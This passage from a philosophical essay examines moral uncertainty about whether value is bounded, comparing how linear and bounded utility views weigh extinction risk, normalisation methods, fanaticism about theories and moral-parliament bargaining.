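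Counting future people changes the comparison much more. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, each death counts as one life lost, and 10^15 future lives depend on avoiding extinction. The table gives the reduction in extinction risk that would justify waiting one more year, with K at 10^12 and no background.

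| View | Cut that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 16 million |
| Bound on the difference each choice makes | 1 in 16,000 |
| Bound on human history, future otherwise secure | 1 in 16 billion |

If each person would have lived for 1,400 years, and a century counts as one life, the cuts in risk needed to justify the delay are 14 times as large. Even then, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough on all three views. But a year's delay doesn't necessarily make AI safer, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

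## Acting when unsure whether value is bounded

The linear and bounded views often disagree, and few people will be certain which is right. One response is to act on the more likely view and ignore the other. This seems reckless in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Someone has 49% credence that the members of an animal species matter morally, and can do them massive harm for a very slight benefit to a human being. The more likely view allows this, despite the 49% chance that it is terrible. The main alternative is to average each option's value across the views, weighting each view by one's credence in it.

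### Why the views need a common scale

A utility function represents how someone ranks gambles. Multiplying all its values by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged, so U and 1,000 × U represent the same view. The multiplier doesn't matter for a single view, because it cancels out of the priority ratio. But in an average of two views, multiplying one view's utilities by 1,000 gives that view 1,000 times as much influence.

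Suppose someone has equal credence in the linear view and the standard curve, with K at 10^12 and no background. If the two views agree on how much it matters to save the million people in b, losing the future matters a thousand times as much on the linear view as on the bounded one, and the combined priority ratio is 500 million. If they instead agree on how much the future matters, b matters only a thousandth as much on the linear view, and the combined ratio is 2 million. The utility functions alone can't settle which assumption is right.

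### Three views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%, which seems to be a rounding error.) On this scale, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a 53% chance of the best future and a 47% chance of extinction.

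They then compare two options. The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If we assign the near-best future the value of the best future in the table, and the dystopia the value of the worst, the expected values are as follows:

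| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999 |

The unbounded view favours the upside-focused option and the other two favour the safety-focused one, so the overall ranking depends on how we scale the views before averaging. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several ways to scale them.

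- **Extinction to best.** All three views agree about the difference in value between extinction and the best future, as in the tables above.
- **Variance.** Each view's values are divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary across a fixed distribution of possible outcomes.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The scale comes from what pairs of views have in common. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so they plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. This means multiplying the unbounded view's values by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about all choices between good futures, so they keep the same scale.

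The next table gives the average for each method, with extinction set to zero. Only figures in the same row are comparable. The variance rows use an illustrative distribution with a 20% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of common-sense utopia. The worst future has a 1% or 5% chance, and extinction accounts for the rest.

| Scale | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
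| Variance, worst future at 1% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Variance, worst future at 5% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill get the same pattern from their own assumptions. The upside-focused option comes out far worse than extinction on the extinction-to-best scale, slightly behind the safety-focused option under variance normalisation, and strongly favoured under pairwise comparison. The two variance rows show that the variance result is delicate. Making the worst future more likely increases the standard deviation on the view without a floor, so that view has less influence and the ranking reverses.

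### Choosing a scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the extinction-to-best scale because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This made the best future correspondingly better on the unbounded view. If the scale fixes that future's value at 1, the value of everything else on that view shrinks, so the view would have less than a billionth of its earlier weight in choices with effects of a known size. It seems absurd that a view on which scale matters should lose its influence because the universe turns out to be large.

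Variance normalisation avoids favouring views merely because they imply higher stakes. But it needs a probability distribution over all possible outcomes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is doubtful that there is a non-arbitrary way to choose one. Using only the options available in each decision would be easier, but Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this can lead to cyclical recommendations. Even a fixed scale may not prevent bad sequences of choices. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory one gives any credence to.

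Pairwise comparison applies to fewer theories because the theories must have something in common, so it would be hard to compare utilitarianism with Kant's ethics this way. This limit matters less here because the linear and bounded views both start from total welfare, and it is natural to suppose that both assign the same value to one life when few others exist. But someone who thinks that utilities only represent rankings of gambles can deny that there is any fact about whether the two values are the same.

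Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a strong conclusion, but they observe that the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view, under both variance and pairwise comparison. The unbounded view should therefore tend to have more influence on the choice when all the options are better than extinction.

### Fanaticism about theories

This brings back the problem that the bound was supposed to solve. The table gives the priority ratio for someone who splits their credence between the linear view and the standard curve in the running example. The middle column shows the ratio that pairwise comparison would give.

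| Credence in the linear view | Ratio if the views agree about b | Ratio if the views agree about the future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 million | 1 million |
| 1% | 11 million | 1 million |
| 10% | 101 million | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 500 million | 2 million |
| 90% | 900 million | 9.9 million |

If the future contained 10^24 lives instead of 10^15, a one-in-a-billion credence in the linear view would be enough to bring the ratio in the middle column to a billion. A tiny credence that value is unbounded can therefore determine the choice, just as a tiny chance of a vast outcome can on the linear view. The last column avoids this only because its scale gives the linear view less influence as the future gets larger.

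In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord reach a similar result for a wider range of theories. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly favours whatever total utilitarianism and critical-level views recommend, even for people who think those views are probably false.

Baker (2024) asks in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* whether the usual remedies for fanaticism about outcomes also work for fanaticism about theories. Bounding value doesn't solve the problem unless every theory to which someone gives any credence is bounded. One might argue that rational people always have bounded utility functions, and that a moral theory must be a utility function that people could rationally adopt. Baker replies that it seems reasonable to value extra happy days equally, however many one already has. Anyone who concedes that this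 might be rational can't rule out unbounded theories.

A more promising remedy is to apply a bounded curve to the values that the theories assign, before averaging them. In Baker's example, someone has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, which values one act at 10 and another at 5. Their remaining credence of 0.00001 is in a fanatical theory, which values the first act at 5 and the second at a million. On a simple average, the second act scores higher, at 15 to 10. With a tanh curve that levels off at 100, the first act scores higher, at about 10 to 5.

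Baker has two objections to this. First, the curve can hide large differences in what is at stake. If a theory with 49% credence assigns 100,000 to one act and a theory with 51% credence assigns 10,000 to the alternative, both values are almost at the limit, so the alternative is chosen even though its assigned value is only a tenth as large. Second, people who are unsure about morality should also be unsure whether to be averse to risk when choosing between theories. If they try to average over that uncertainty too, far more is again at stake under the risk-neutral rule, and fanaticism returns in the choice between rules.

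Another idea is to ignore theories we know to be false. We may know that Pascal's mugger is lying, but Baker doubts that we know every high-stakes moral theory to be false. He points out that any theory has amplified versions, on which we should do the same things but the choice matters, say, a billion times more. It is hard to see what evidence could rule all of them out. But this doesn't especially help the linear view, because the bounded view has amplified versions too.

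Baker also rejects scales designed to give theories equal influence. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a mock religion about taking it easy. Most of us would expect the demanding view to have more influence on the person's choices, but these scales would prevent that. Baker concludes that averaging across theories is less plausible than its rivals. He leaves open the possibility of defending averaging by arguing that there is a single correct, non-fanatical rule for choosing under uncertainty, which people should follow even if they doubt it.

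### Bargaining before the facts are known

One of the rivals is a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Wei Dai described a puzzle about such bargains in an October 2014 forum post. A total utilitarian and an egoist don't yet know whether the universe can support an enormous amount of computation or a vastly larger amount. They agree that the utilitarian will give the egoist $1 million if the universe is small, and the egoist will give the utilitarian $100,000 if it is large. The utilitarian accepts these terms because resources could do much more good in the large universe.

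Delegates for the linear and bounded views could make a similar deal. Suppose the future is equally likely to hold 10^15 or 10^24 lives. Each side starts with half the votes, and its utility is proportional to its share of them. The linear delegates could offer all their votes in the smaller case for half of the bounded delegates' votes in the larger one. The bounded delegates would accept, because both futures are worth almost the same to them and they would gain twice as many votes as they gave up. The linear delegates would benefit too, because votes in the larger case are worth a billion times as much to them as votes in the smaller one.

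Wei Dai thought we probably live in a universe of the smaller kind. The delegates who care about astronomical stakes would therefore have traded away their votes here, and the parliament should now care little about such stakes. But he presented this as a puzzle rather than a conclusion. He still seemed to care about the size of the future, and he asked whether he should act as if the deal had taken place. In his later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he accepts that a total utilitarian may not be persuaded. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this kind of reasoning as a way to resist their conclusion that the unbounded view has more at stake.

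The argument depends on honouring a deal that nobody made. One could instead honour only the deals the delegates would have made with today's evidence. If they knew the universe was small, the linear delegates would have no reason to give up their votes in it. This avoids basing decisions on outdated beliefs about physics, but it rules out trades both sides would once have welcomed.

Extinction still matters even if the deal is binding, because decisions then follow the bounded view, on which it is worth giving up b for any cut in extinction risk larger than about one in a million.

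### Verdicts that hold on every scale

Changing the scale changes how much influence a view has, but not which option is best on that view. If the same option is best on every view that someone takes seriously, it is also best on any weighted average of them. In the running example, the combined priority ratio therefore always lies between one million and one billion. A programme that costs as much as b and cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 is better than b on every scale, as long as survival leads to a good future.

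When the views disagree, the scale can matter more than the credences. The table shows the minimum credence in the linear view needed for its preferred option to win, if the remaining credence is in the bounded view with no background.

| Option the linear view prefers | If the views agree about b | If the views agree about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10 million instead of saving b | 0.9% | 90% |
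| Cutting the risk of a small human future by 1 in 100,000 instead of saving b | 0.001% | 1% |
| Rejecting the world government that removes a 1% extinction risk | 0.02% | 20% |

In the second row, the bounded view narrowly prefers saving b to preventing a small human future, but anyone with more than about 1% credence in the linear view should have the opposite preference on both scales. The choice of scale matters most in the first row. Someone with equal credence in the two views should make the cut if the scale makes the views agree about b, and save the million people if it makes them agree about the future.

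Even the programme that cuts extinction risk by one in 100,000 is no longer favoured by every view if someone also takes seriously the view that only people now alive count, because on that view the cut must be at least one in 8,000. If they split their credence between that view and the bounded view, 9% credence in the bounded view is enough to favour the programme when both views assign the same value to b, but 93% is needed when both treat extinction as equally bad.

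The possibility of bad futures matters just as much. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the linear view, the bounded view with a symmetric floor and the bounded view with no floor, and survival leads to either 10^15 good lives or 10^15 bad ones. If the views are scaled to agree about the value of the good future, survival is better than extinction only if the chance of the bad future is below one in 335. With pairwise comparison, that chance need only be below about one in three. Survival is better on every scale only if the chance is below about one in 1,000, the limit on the view without a floor.
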